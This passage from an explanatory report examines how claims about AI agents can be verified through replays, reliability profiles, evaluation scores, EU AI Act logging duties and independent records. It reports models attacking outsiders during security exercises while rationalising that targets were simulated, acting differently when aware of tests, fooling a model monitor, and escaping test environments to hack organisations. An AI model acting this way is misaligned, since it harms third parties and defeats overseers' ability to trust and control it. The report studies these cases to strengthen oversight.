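They then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. To see how much this mattered, write p₀ for the share of runs that continued the attack with the 16 additions alone, and p₁ for the share that continued with the extra section as well:

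p₀ − p₁ = 1 − 3/25 = 0.88

The instruction stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, while the evidence about the maintainer had stopped it in none. With only 25 runs, the true share of runs in which the agent would ignore the instruction could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. Even so, the attack clearly depended much more on whether the summary prohibited it than on whether the maintainer was real.

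This is fairly strong evidence that the reason given in the transcript did not cause the attack. It isn't conclusive, because the answers and the attacks came from separate runs. A model that recognises a real person when asked might still write that the person is simulated while working on a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to judge such situations correctly in conversation without having the same effect on its behaviour during long tasks.

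The gap also appeared in other models. Six of the seven models the researchers replayed often attacked under conditions in which, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

In its September assessment, Anthropic used replays on three of its own incidents, with a different result each time.

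| Model | Reason suggested by the original transcript | Result of the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It took the internet for a simulation | Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference; only unambiguous evidence stopped it |
| Internal research model | It stopped because it realised its target was real | It continued the attack in most replays |
| Opus 4.7 | It assumed that a real company was a permitted target | It attacked much less often after clues that nobody had authorised this |

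For Opus 4.7, the replays support the reason given in the transcript. For the research model, they suggest that it may have stopped by luck. This shows how misleading a single transcript can be, because the model stopped immediately after it recognised its mistake, and a reader would naturally have concluded that it respected the limits of the exercise.

A replay is still an alternative continuation, and the model may notice the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it was too aware of being in a simulation. In their 100 exercises, the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up. An agent may behave differently once it stops believing its environment is real.

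Few outsiders could run these tests, which require the full transcript, the same version of the model and, to read the reasoning, access that companies do not usually give customers. AISI and Anthropic agreed that only a few researchers at each organisation could analyse the unredacted transcripts. AISI is also sharing them with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review. A customer in a dispute over an email would usually have to accept the vendor's replay or find someone to whom the vendor would give access.

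### What stayed uncertain about the motive

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it reached the conclusion that let it carry on. They think it was biased towards completing its task, but say this is difficult to analyse. They had no information about how Anthropic trained the model, and most of their evidence is the model's own words.

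Anthropic had the training data and searched it for the source of the biased reasoning in its own incidents. It found examples in training runs but no single root cause, and the bias did not become more common as training went on.

At least three explanations fit the evidence. The model may have talked itself into a false belief and then acted on it. It may have judged the situation more accurately but written down a convenient excuse. Or the question of whether anyone was real may not have influenced its actions. The replays count heavily against an ordinary honest mistake but don't distinguish well between these three. A more direct test would be to edit the reasoning, for example by deleting the sentence about simulation. If the attack continues, it probably didn't depend on that sentence.

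It is also unclear why newer models behave better. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 attacked an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news account, reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

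There is some evidence for each view, and both could be true. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended), while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. On the other side, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The distinction matters to customers because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test offers little protection in ordinary use.

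### Turning "safe" into a claim that can fail

The claim "our agent is safe" specifies no policy, scope or test, so it covers every situation, including those the operator did not think to test. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not reveal the risk of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a security exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and contained mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

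The Agent Reliability Profile proposed by Hsu and colleagues replaces the general claim with one about a single deployment, D, which includes the model, harness, tools, credentials and accountable owner. The scope of the claim has five parts:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the level of autonomy, O the domain where the agent operates, A⁺ and A⁻ the classes of action it may and may not take, and C the controls around it. Autonomy runs from T0, where the agent can only make suggestions, to T4, where it acts within set limits and people find out afterwards. At T2, a person approves each material action and sees exactly what it will affect.

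Dana's firm might fill in the profile like this for its bill-paying agent. The entries are invented, but the conditions for failure follow Hsu and colleagues.

| Part of the claim | Example entry | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | T2: a person approves each payment and sees the account number | Approval logs show people accepting everything by reflex |
| Domain | Invoices in pounds from existing suppliers | The agent goes ahead with an invoice in euros |
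| Actions | May read invoices and create payments; may not change suppliers' bank details | Its credentials allow it to change bank details |
| Controls | A payment gateway checks each grant | The gateway check appears in the documents but not in the running system |

An auditor can establish which permissions the agent had at a given time by reading the list that the payment service enforced, without running the agent. It is harder to support a claim about the agent's behaviour, such as that it would always stop at an invoice in euros, because tests can refute such a claim but never prove it.

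The profile also sets minimum standards, or "floors". If the agent fails a safety floor, nobody can issue the profile, however good the agent's average performance. The claim has an expiry date, and a material change, such as a new model version or an extra tool, can narrow or void it earlier. Two levels of assurance rank below independent verification. At the first, a profile records only what the institution asserts, and at the second, someone has tested the deployment in its own environment.

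The claim expires if the agent operates outside its boundary, but the domain part of the claim is false if the agent carries on after leaving its domain. If the agent pays an invoice in euros, the firm could argue that the claim had expired, while the buyer could argue that it had failed. A contract should probably specify that the claim fails if the agent itself goes outside the boundary, and expires only if somebody else changes the deployment or its use.

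An operator can also narrow a claim until it is nearly useless. If the profile covers only invoices under £50, Dana's firm learns nothing from it about the payment to Marsh. Even a broad profile doesn't cover fairness, legal compliance or whether the agent's cybersecurity is adequate, so an operator shouldn't summarise it as "safe" in a brochure.

### What an evaluation score supports

Operators often support safety claims with test scores. One common claim Zhao examines is that an evaluation shows an agent can catch excessive permissions, such as a bill-paying agent's permission to delete accounts. Checking this claim includes comparing the score on each data source with a trivial baseline.

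The baseline could be a checker that flags everything. Suppose an operator tests its checker on two collections of 100 agents each. In collection A, 90 agents have excessive permissions, and in collection B only ten do. A common score, F₁, combines how many problems the checker finds with how many of its flags are correct:

F₁ = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all real problems)

These figures are made up to show the calculation.

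| Data | Checker's flags | Correct flags | Checker's F₁ | F₁ from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection A | 86 | 81 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Collection B | 15 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Both together | 101 | 87 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The operator could truthfully advertise a score of 0.92 on A, although the baseline of flagging everything would have scored higher. On B, the checker scores only 0.48 but does far better than the baseline. The combined score hides both comparisons. The choice of measure matters too, because the checker avoids half of the baseline's false alarms on A, and this has little effect on F₁.

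A score also depends on what information the checker had. CatchBench, which Zhao cites, distinguishes among an agent's configuration before a run, the steps recorded so far during the run, and the record of the finished run. Finding a problem in the finished record does not show that the checker could have stopped the agent in time.

Even a well-designed evaluation may not predict results elsewhere. Zhao quotes a warning in a NIST draft that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". The tests that followed the security incidents are an example. In the exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5.1 attacked an outsider in 0.3% of runs. When Anthropic built a simulated replica of its own Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time. The two tests counted somewhat different things, but an operator who quoted only the lower figure, even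 with an attestation, would give a very favourable impression.

Scores are even harder to interpret when a model is aware of being tested. In the safety audit of Mythos 5.2, investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model recognised a test (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked such signs to a concrete choice by the model, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, a good result is evidence of how the model behaved in the audit, but much weaker evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

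### Rules about meaning

Some claims are hard to check even when the period they cover has ended and the records are complete, such as the claim that an agent disclosed nothing that could identify a customer.

A program can check a rule such as "every payment needs a grant" using fields in a log. It can't always check the disclosure rule, even if the log contains the full text of every email. It can search the emails for customers' names and account numbers, but a phrase like "the retired judge who keeps bees in our village" could identify a customer without either. Whether it does depends on what the recipient already knows, which isn't in any log.

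An operator can have a language model read every email and judge whether it identifies anyone. Suppose the agent sent 10,000 emails, of which 20 identified a customer, and the model catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. It would flag about 219 emails, 19 of them correctly, which is few enough for people to read carefully. But it would still miss one disclosure, and a random sample of a few hundred of the emails it passed would very probably not include that one.

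An operator can know a judge's error rate only by comparing its verdicts with people's labels on emails like the ones it will read. The judge should also see as little of the agent's commentary as possible. The model judge that monitored Mythos 5 failed because it accepted the agent's claims about simulation.

Human judges can bring in knowledge that isn't in the text, such as how many retired judges live in the village. They also disagree with each other and get tired. Järviniemi and colleagues faced a similar problem in deciding which of a model's arguments were invalid. They listed 15 types, explained why they considered each invalid, and counted how often each occurred. A reader who disagrees about one type can remove it and recount, which wouldn't be possible with only an overall verdict.

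An operator could do the same for disclosures. It could forbid specific items, such as names, addresses and account numbers, and have a program check for them. For everything else, it could specify the judge, the judge's instructions and the person who settles disagreements. If it had a complete record of the emails, it could then support the claim that this judge reviewed every external email in March and that a person resolved every flag. That claim covers only the review, since an email that passed may still have identified someone.

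## Which claims would the logging rules in law and standards settle?

Operators have mostly been free to choose which records their agents keep. The EU's AI Act will limit that freedom by requiring "high-risk" AI systems to be able to log events while they run. An operator could then truthfully claim that its logging complies with the law. A customer might take this to mean that the log can settle a dispute, which is a much stronger claim.

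Suppose that in March 2028 a retailer uses a vendor's hiring agent, which reads job applications, scores them and emails rejections. The retailer claims that a recruiter reviewed every rejection before the agent sent it. In the Act's terms, the vendor is the agent's provider and the retailer is its deployer.

### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, or help the deployer monitor its operation.

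The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For any other system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The article doesn't mention an email's recipient, a person's approval or protection against later changes to the log.

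Article 14, as Zhao summarises it, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a record of each review.

| Article | What it requires | Who must do it | For how long |
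|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | A system that can log relevant events | Provider | The system's lifetime |
| 14 | A system that people can oversee | Provider | No period for records |
| 19 | Keeping the automatic logs | Provider, if it controls them | At least six months |
| 26(6) | Keeping the automatic logs | Deployer, if it controls them | At least six months |

The six months are a minimum. The law, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*, requires keeping logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, unless other laws set a different rule. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

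The retailer and the vendor might both hold a copy of the hiring agent's log. This protects against one of them losing it, but the copies aren't independent records, because the same software wrote both, and any rejection it left out would be missing from both.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act classifies systems by their use, so being an agent does not make a system high-risk. A system can be high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, or Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses.

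The hiring agent would very probably be high-risk because of its role in employment. The shopping agent, the document agent and Dana's bill-paying agent probably would not be, although each could do expensive damage. Most of the claims examined so far are therefore about agents that Article 12 may not cover.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), which amended the Act, also narrowed the rules for when AI systems in products count as high-risk. Such a system can be high-risk if it is a "safety component", which now depends on whether the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A system meant only for convenience, automation or user assistance doesn't qualify. An agent's classification by this route therefore depends heavily on how the provider describes it.

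The amendment mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of technology codes. Organisations that apply to assess high-risk systems use these codes to specify which types they can assess. A code for agents doesn't make any agent high-risk.

The same amendment postponed the logging and oversight duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The stated reasons include delays in preparing the technical standards that providers need. For machinery, the Commission will instead add equivalent requirements, including on keeping logs, to the machinery rules by August 2028.

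If the vendor put its hiring agent on the market in November 2027, the agent would count as an older system, and the high-risk rules would apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The provision doesn't specify whether replacing an agent's language model is a significant change. Vendors replace models often, so the answer could determine whether many older agents have to comply.

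### Who may see the logs

Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, a national authority can ask the vendor for the logs, but it must make a "reasoned request", and the vendor has to provide only the logs under its control. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate with authorities.

Authorities can also check more than the logs. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, providers must give them full access to the documentation and the training and test data they need. Authorities can see source code only if other checks have failed or proved insufficient and they need the code to assess whether the system complies.

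The AI Office, part of the Commission, generally supervises an AI system if the same company made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and some financial services. For example, it would supervise a hiring agent that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, while a national authority would supervise one that a start-up built on OpenAI's model.

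The amendment gives the AI Office powers over the systems it supervises. Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can also order a company to explain its system or preserve relevant data, and can fine the company for a misleading answer.

These powers are useful only if the records still exist. The Office can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement ends, but a company may be able to delete its logs lawfully after six months. An order to preserve data would come too late if nobody complained before then.

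A rejected applicant has much weaker rights under these articles. The retailer must tell applicants that it uses the system, but none of the logging articles gives them a right to see the log. They might get some of it through data protection law or a lawsuit. A business customer has to negotiate access in its contract.

### What a compliant log could settle

Two vendors could both comply with Article 12 and produce very different logs. One might record every rejection with the applicant's address, the score and the recruiter who reviewed it. The other might record only scores, errors and software updates, reasonably believing that these are what the retailer needs for monitoring. Nobody could use the second log to check the retailer's claim about reviews, because its entries would lack the necessary fields.

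The first log is much better, but the agent still writes it, so the log could omit rejections or list reviews that never happened. If an entry lacked a review, the recruiter might still have done one that the agent didn't record.

The following table assumes that the auditor has only the log and that it contains every field the vendor could reasonably include.

| Claim about the hiring agent | What the log could settle | What else an auditor would need |
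|---|---|---|
| It rejected this applicant on 3 March | Supports the claim, if the vendor doesn't invent entries | The mail gateway's record of delivery |
| It was running version 4 that day | Supports the claim, if the logged version is reliable | Attestation, or an independent record of installed versions |
| It never emailed a rejection at night | Could refute the claim with one entry, but not support it | A complete list of the agent's emails |
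| A recruiter reviewed every rejection | Neither supports nor refutes it | Complete, independent records of emails and approvals |
| It rejected the applicant for lacking a licence | Shows the stated reason only | Repeated runs with the licence added |
| It is safe to use for hiring | Could reveal problems, but not support the claim | A narrower claim with defined tests |

Complying with the logging rules is most useful for claims about single events, and it makes some other claims easier to refute. Compliance alone doesn't support any of the universal claims that operators like to make. The rules are mostly vague about which fields a log must contain, though logs for biometric systems must identify the people who verified a match. Such a log could still omit a whole search, and its entries wouldn't show how carefully those people checked the match.

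Deployers can add records of their own. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for small businesses from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not evidence of human oversight. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what the reviewer can decide, what triggers an intervention and how problems get escalated. For the retailer, these records would show that it had a review process, but showing that the process covered every rejection would still depend on the emails.

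### The technical standards are unfinished

Technical standards may fill in some of the detail that Article 12 leaves out. Under the Act, a provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. If a standard listed the recipient and approver as required fields, most vendors would probably log them.

Two standards on AI system logging are at a late stage. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, entered its final-draft stage on 28 August 2026. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC listed their draft, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, as "under approval" in late September. Neither was final then, but a final ISO ballot usually takes about eight weeks, so ISO's text may have been approved since. Zhao could not read either draft, so it is unclear whether they specify who should write the records.

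The US standards agency NIST is drafting voluntary guidance on related subjects. It published initial drafts of AI 300-1, on public documentation, in July 2026 and AI 200-2, on evaluation, in August. Both were still initial drafts in September. They wouldn't require an operator to keep a log of an agent's actions, but they could affect claims about identity and safety.

The AI 300-1 draft covers datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to future work. A vendor could follow it carefully and still publish nothing about the approval step that decides whether a proposed rejection is emailed. The draft lets industries add their own fields, but has no standard field for such controls. In a comment, Zhao asked NIST to include a question about what determines whether a model's proposed action takes effect. The answers would make it easier to check whether an agent is the one its documentation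 describes.

For AI 200-2, Zhao proposed that each evaluation record identify exactly what was tested. Without this, a buyer may not know whether a score describes the model alone or the agent with its tools and approval step. With it, the buyer could compare the tested system with the one on sale.

### US state laws cover developers

US state laws instead place duties on the companies that develop the most powerful models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that, since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and will require them to report critical incidents within 72 hours.

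Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

These laws don't require the retailer in the example to record anything about a rejected applicant, but they could produce evidence about the company that made the underlying model. An incident report is the developer's account of one event. A year without reports might mean there were no critical incidents, the developer missed them, or it decided they didn't meet the definition.

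An independent audit would help more, since the auditor could ask for evidence instead of waiting for the developer to report. But if the auditor has only logs that the developer wrote, Zhao's coverage corollary still applies, and the auditor can't support a claim that the developer followed its safety framework every time. The value of the Illinois audits will depend partly on whether auditors can also get records from cloud providers, customers and others outside the company.

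### What the European Commission could obtain

Regulators are already finding out how much they can learn from a company's records. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during testing.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report recounted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in general terms that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't escape from.

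*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's annual sales.

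The cases concern the Act's rules for developers of powerful models, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August. Article 12 doesn't apply to anyone yet, so the Commission is asking about logs that the companies had no legal duty to keep in any particular form.

This could matter for one of the Commission's questions, which is reportedly whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. One reliable record of an attack on a German company would show that they did, but to rule it out, investigators would need a complete record of the agents' outside connections during the tests. The companies' networks may have kept one. The hacked organisations also have their own logs, but an organisation that never noticed an attack won't know to come forward.

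Explanations will be harder to rely on. Anthropic has already withdrawn its first account of what its model believed during those three attacks. The Commission would need the transcripts to form its own view, because a written summary alone would leave it depending on the company's interpretation.

The companies may also dispute whether the Act applies at all. It exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the issue as whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If it doesn't, the Commission could lack the power to demand records from testing, when both breaches happened.

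### Should the rules name a second writer?

Zhao proposes guidance under which the operator of each deployment would name a second writer, such as an authorisation server or a gateway, for every class of consequential action. The operator would regularly compare the second writer's record with the agent's. The retailer might name its mail gateway for rejection emails and its login system for recruiters' approvals.

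A defender of Article 12 could reply that logs don't need to prove everything by themselves. The Act also requires documentation, monitoring and human oversight, and authorities can inspect other records. An inspector who suspected that the hiring agent's log was incomplete could ask for the mail server's log and compare the two. The threat of a fine would also discourage a vendor from hiding entries.

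This is a good argument for leaving some discretion to regulators, who can investigate the cases that matter most. It is weaker for customers and applicants, who lack a regulator's powers. Even an inspector can't compare the agent's log with a mail log that the retailer deleted or never kept. Penalties for lying also do little about software that omits events by accident, as SWE-agent did in the *Hearsay* study.

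Cost is a serious objection to Zhao's proposal. For email and payments, many companies already have records from a gateway or a bank, so the main expense would be matching these to the agent's log. An agent that browses websites, runs code and changes files has many more ways to act. The operator might have to block some of these actions or install new monitoring, and then pay somebody to investigate every mismatch. Zhao hasn't tested the method on a real deployment, so there is no good estimate of the total cost.

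Small operators would also struggle to find an independent writer. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* suggests that they could use separate keys, an outside audit service or an observer with read-only access. These options are cheaper than a separate department, but they offer less protection if the same person can change both records.

Applying the rule to every agent would be excessive. In *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, Neely (2026) argues that a chat log is enough for an agent that writes summaries or books meetings, but that stronger records are needed when an agent spends money, commits the business to something or advises a customer. The retailer's agent does none of these when it rejects an applicant, so a better rule would also require stronger records for decisions that significantly affect a person.

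Neely also describes a product demonstration in which an agent had a $25 refund limit, and a control outside the model allowed an $18 refund but blocked one of $40. Such a control prevents mistakes as well as recording them. If an operator would want one anyway, the second record adds relatively little cost.

The privacy objection is that a second record creates a second collection of personal data that somebody could steal or misuse. The mail gateway's record would show who had been turned down for a job, and perhaps why. *An Evidence Model* warns that capturing more events can conflict with duties to limit or delete data. Even the first log raises this problem. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for deciding how long to keep such data, but the operator still has to justify any longer period.

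Zhao proposes keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs, and limiting access and retention. To check that a recruiter reviewed every rejection, the gateway would need each email's time, an identifier linking it to the approval, and a way to recognise the recipient and the text, but not the text itself.

The retailer could also replace the recipient's address with a hash, but an ordinary hash would give little protection because anyone with a list of applicants could hash each address and look for a match. A hash made with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The retailer would need to give the key to an auditor, and could destroy it when the retention period ended.

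Minimising the data means that an auditor can't later check compliance with a rule that nobody anticipated. If an applicant alleged that the rejection emails contained insulting language, an auditor could use the gateway's hashes to confirm that a copy of an email was genuine, but not to recover an email that everyone had deleted.

On balance, a second-writer rule seems worthwhile for payments, binding commitments and decisions that significantly affect people. It would support claims about every action better than requiring extra fields in the agent's own log would. The rule should start with emails and payments, which often already have independent records. Operators could extend it as they learn what it costs.

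The rule would also have to specify whom the second writer must be independent of. A gateway run by another team in the same firm, one of Zhao's examples, could satisfy the retailer's auditors. An applicant suing the retailer would have reason to want a record from outside the firm, such as a log kept by the applicant's email provider.

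## Does verifiability make anyone accountable?

Suppose the retailer follows Zhao's proposal, and an auditor confirms from its mail gateway and login records that a recruiter's account approved every rejection in March 2028. An applicant whom the agent wrongly rejected may still get no explanation and no second look. The verified claim helps her only if somebody can use it to question the retailer and make it change something.

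### Can anyone be accountable without records?

Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This follows almost directly from their definition, which makes accountability depend on what an auditor can establish from the record alone.

The claim is less obvious on Bovens's definition, in which an actor answers to a forum and may face consequences. A court might order the retailer to compensate the applicant for an unlawful rejection without learning which tool calls led to it. A law could make operators bear the loss whenever they can't show what their agents did. Under such a law, the retailer would face consequences even though nobody could audit its agent.

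The court would still need some evidence, such as the rejection email, and much more if the case depended on whether the retailer had taken reasonable care or whether the vendor was more to blame. So Nian and colleagues are right about accountability for conduct, but an organisation can be held accountable for an outcome with far less detailed records than they require.

### The argument that verification can backfire

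Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that verification can make accountability worse. They criticize the cryptographic and statistical methods that let outsiders check a company's claims about its AI without full access to the system. To design such a method, researchers have to turn a complicated governance problem into something a computer can represent. Paris and colleagues argue that this relies on unexamined shared assumptions, and that the resulting methods contain systematic fallacies. Dishonest companies can exploit the loopholes, and the public ends up trusting a process that doesn't deserve it. They want researchers to work across disciplines and also develop non-technical ways of verifying claims.

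The retailer's claim shows how such a loophole could arise with an agent. The applicant wants to know whether a person considered her application, but the records can show only that somebody approved the rejection, as with Dana's approvals. The retailer saves money if it lets recruiters approve rejections without reading the applications, and it still passes the check.

A claim about identity has a similar gap. The vendor might use attestation to prove that the approved hiring agent scored every application, but, as Bicakci warns, the approved model could still be biased or its scoring criteria unsound. Claims about performance are vulnerable too. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that six of nine cryptographic certification schemes did not fully prevent providers from passing the audit with models that then fail on new data.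 Auditors can prevent this by testing on data independent of the model and its training.

Companies can also exploit explanations. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires*, which discusses insurance, uses the term "interpretability arbitrage" for cases where a company's explanations of its model satisfy regulators while the decisions stay the same.

There is good evidence that the loopholes exist. It is less clear that verification increases misplaced trust overall, because a customer who would have believed an unverified brochure loses nothing when somebody checks part of it. Researchers could test whether it does by showing one group a narrow verified claim and another an ordinary brochure, then asking both what they think the company has shown. Zhao's method at least requires the operator to write down the narrow claim, so a careful reader can see how far it falls short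 of the claim that matters.

### Why a false record can pass every check

*Record Sufficiency*, by the independent researcher Amadeus Brandes, examines a related gap in the records of individual decisions. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and a reader can use it to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes distinguishes four properties that people easily confuse.

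Conformance covers what software can check from the record alone, such as whether a rejection record names a reviewer, a rule and a date, and whether its parts agree. Adequacy is whether the answers are specific enough to use. "Did not meet our requirements" fills the field for a reason but gives the applicant nothing to challenge, and a reader has to catch that. Fidelity is whether the record is true, and establishing this requires evidence from outside the record. Merits concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record can document a wrong decision, and somebody may discover the mistake by reading it.

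To see what software could detect, Brandes wrote three synthetic records, about a data label, the release of an image and a change to a clinical trial's registration. Brandes then made 164 variants, each with one defect, and ran four checks on them. The simplest check only tests whether a record follows its required format. The other three look for fields that a particular domain requires, for empty answers and for contradictions.

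| Defect | Variants | Rejected by format validation | Rejected by at least one of the four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required section is missing | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| An answer is empty | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A field required in that domain is missing | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Two parts conflict, such as a rule citing evidence that the record doesn't list | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The perfect score in the last column is weak evidence, because Brandes designed both the defects and the checks. Five example records that came with the format are more informative. They passed all four checks even though they contained the same instructions for challenging a data label as for challenging the admission of a piece of software.

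Brandes also falsified the record about the data label. The human annotators had split two to one, and a model's suggestion had matched the minority's label. In the false version, everyone had agreed. It differed from the true record in 15 values and passed every check.

By the reasoning of Zhao's lemma, no check of the record alone could have caught the falsification, because an honest record of a unanimous vote could have been identical to the false one. To catch it, someone would have had to compare the record with the annotation platform's own log.

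In another test, the record was truthful but the decision was wrong. The rule covered only changes made after a trial had begun enrolling patients, and the dates in the record showed that this change came before enrollment began. All four checks passed, but a reader who applied the rule to the dates would find the mistake. A truthful record can therefore help a reader find an error that no general-purpose software would flag.

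*Verify Claims, Not Scores* found a similar separation in agents assessed on investment results. When the researchers bypassed the component that verified the quality of decisions, every action still had a provenance record and passed the feasibility check. The largest fall in value was 9.9%, the smallest in any of the reported tests. The result looked good, but nobody had any basis for claiming that the decisions were sound.

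Real records can be much worse than Brandes's synthetic ones. Brandes examined 25 statements from a public EU database in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades. Eighteen statements had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. In one, the required field for the facts contained only the French word for "empty". None included a way to challenge the decision, partly because the database has no field for it. EU law requires that information in the separate notice to the affected user.

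### What record-keeping does to organisations

People often write, approve or correct the records about an automated system, and having to keep records changes how they work. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe et al., 2025) surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who built, managed or used algorithmic systems. It adapts the idea of "capture" from Philip Agre, who described in 1993 how employers reorganise work so that computers can track it.

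Of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive. Some said that colleagues had become more careful with customers' details or more serious about documentation.

But 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described "people performing mass changes to information" to match their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues also list subtler methods, such as delaying an entry or choosing a favourable category for an event. *Record Sufficiency* treats this list as behaviour respondents had described, but most of it seems to be the researchers' account of what employees might do.

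The survey can't show how common falsification is. Its respondents were recruited through an online platform, most had five years' experience or less, and the questions covered algorithmic systems in general. Resistance also included cases where employees lacked the skills to use the record-keeping system. Still, one detailed account is enough to show that the threat is real.

A tamper-evident log with daily outside checkpoints would have exposed that trick. But an employee who knew about the checkpoints could enter the false figure on the first day instead, and only a second record would reveal it.

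Records can also create a false impression that somebody is in charge. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes organisations in which people keep the formal authority to approve an agent's decisions after there are too many for them to understand. It argues that this happens even when reviewers are well trained and diligent, because their capacity is limited. One option it considers is to admit that the system acts autonomously and hold the whole organisation accountable instead of the individual approver. That would be fairer to the recruiter, who may not realistically have been able to review 400 applications in a morning.

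Good records can at least expose this situation. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on the use of AI by government agencies, suggests random audits to find officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them. An agency could also monitor how often each official overrides the system. If officials never override it, or seem to do so at random, their review is probably not meaningful.

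Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a system at the health insurer Cigna that reportedly let doctors deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, a recruiter would approve 400 rejections in eight minutes. Timestamps that close together could refute a claim that someone had carefully considered every application, but longer gaps wouldn't support the claim, because the recruiter could have been doing something else. If managers set a target for overrides, recruiters could meet it by overriding every twentieth recommendation without reading any of them.

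### Who can use the evidence

The people with the strongest reason to challenge an agent's decision often have the least evidence. For the hiring agent, the position might look like this:

| Who | Likely access | Likely skill | Power over the retailer or vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | The rejection email; perhaps more through a legal claim | Usually needs help to interpret a log | Can complain or sue |
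| Retailer, as the buyer | Its own gateway's records and whatever the contract provides | Varies with its size | Can withhold payment or change vendor |
| Independent auditor | What the client or the law makes available | Can match records and test controls | Can refuse a favourable report, if others care about it |
| Regulator | Can demand records, within legal limits | May depend on outside experts | Can impose fines or order changes |

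An applicant may not know there is anything to challenge. Rane (2025), in *Position*, points out that people affected by a decision often can't see that AI was used in it, and argues that this erodes their ability to understand and contest the decision. A plain notice that an agent scored her application could help an applicant more than a perfect hash chain she never hears about.

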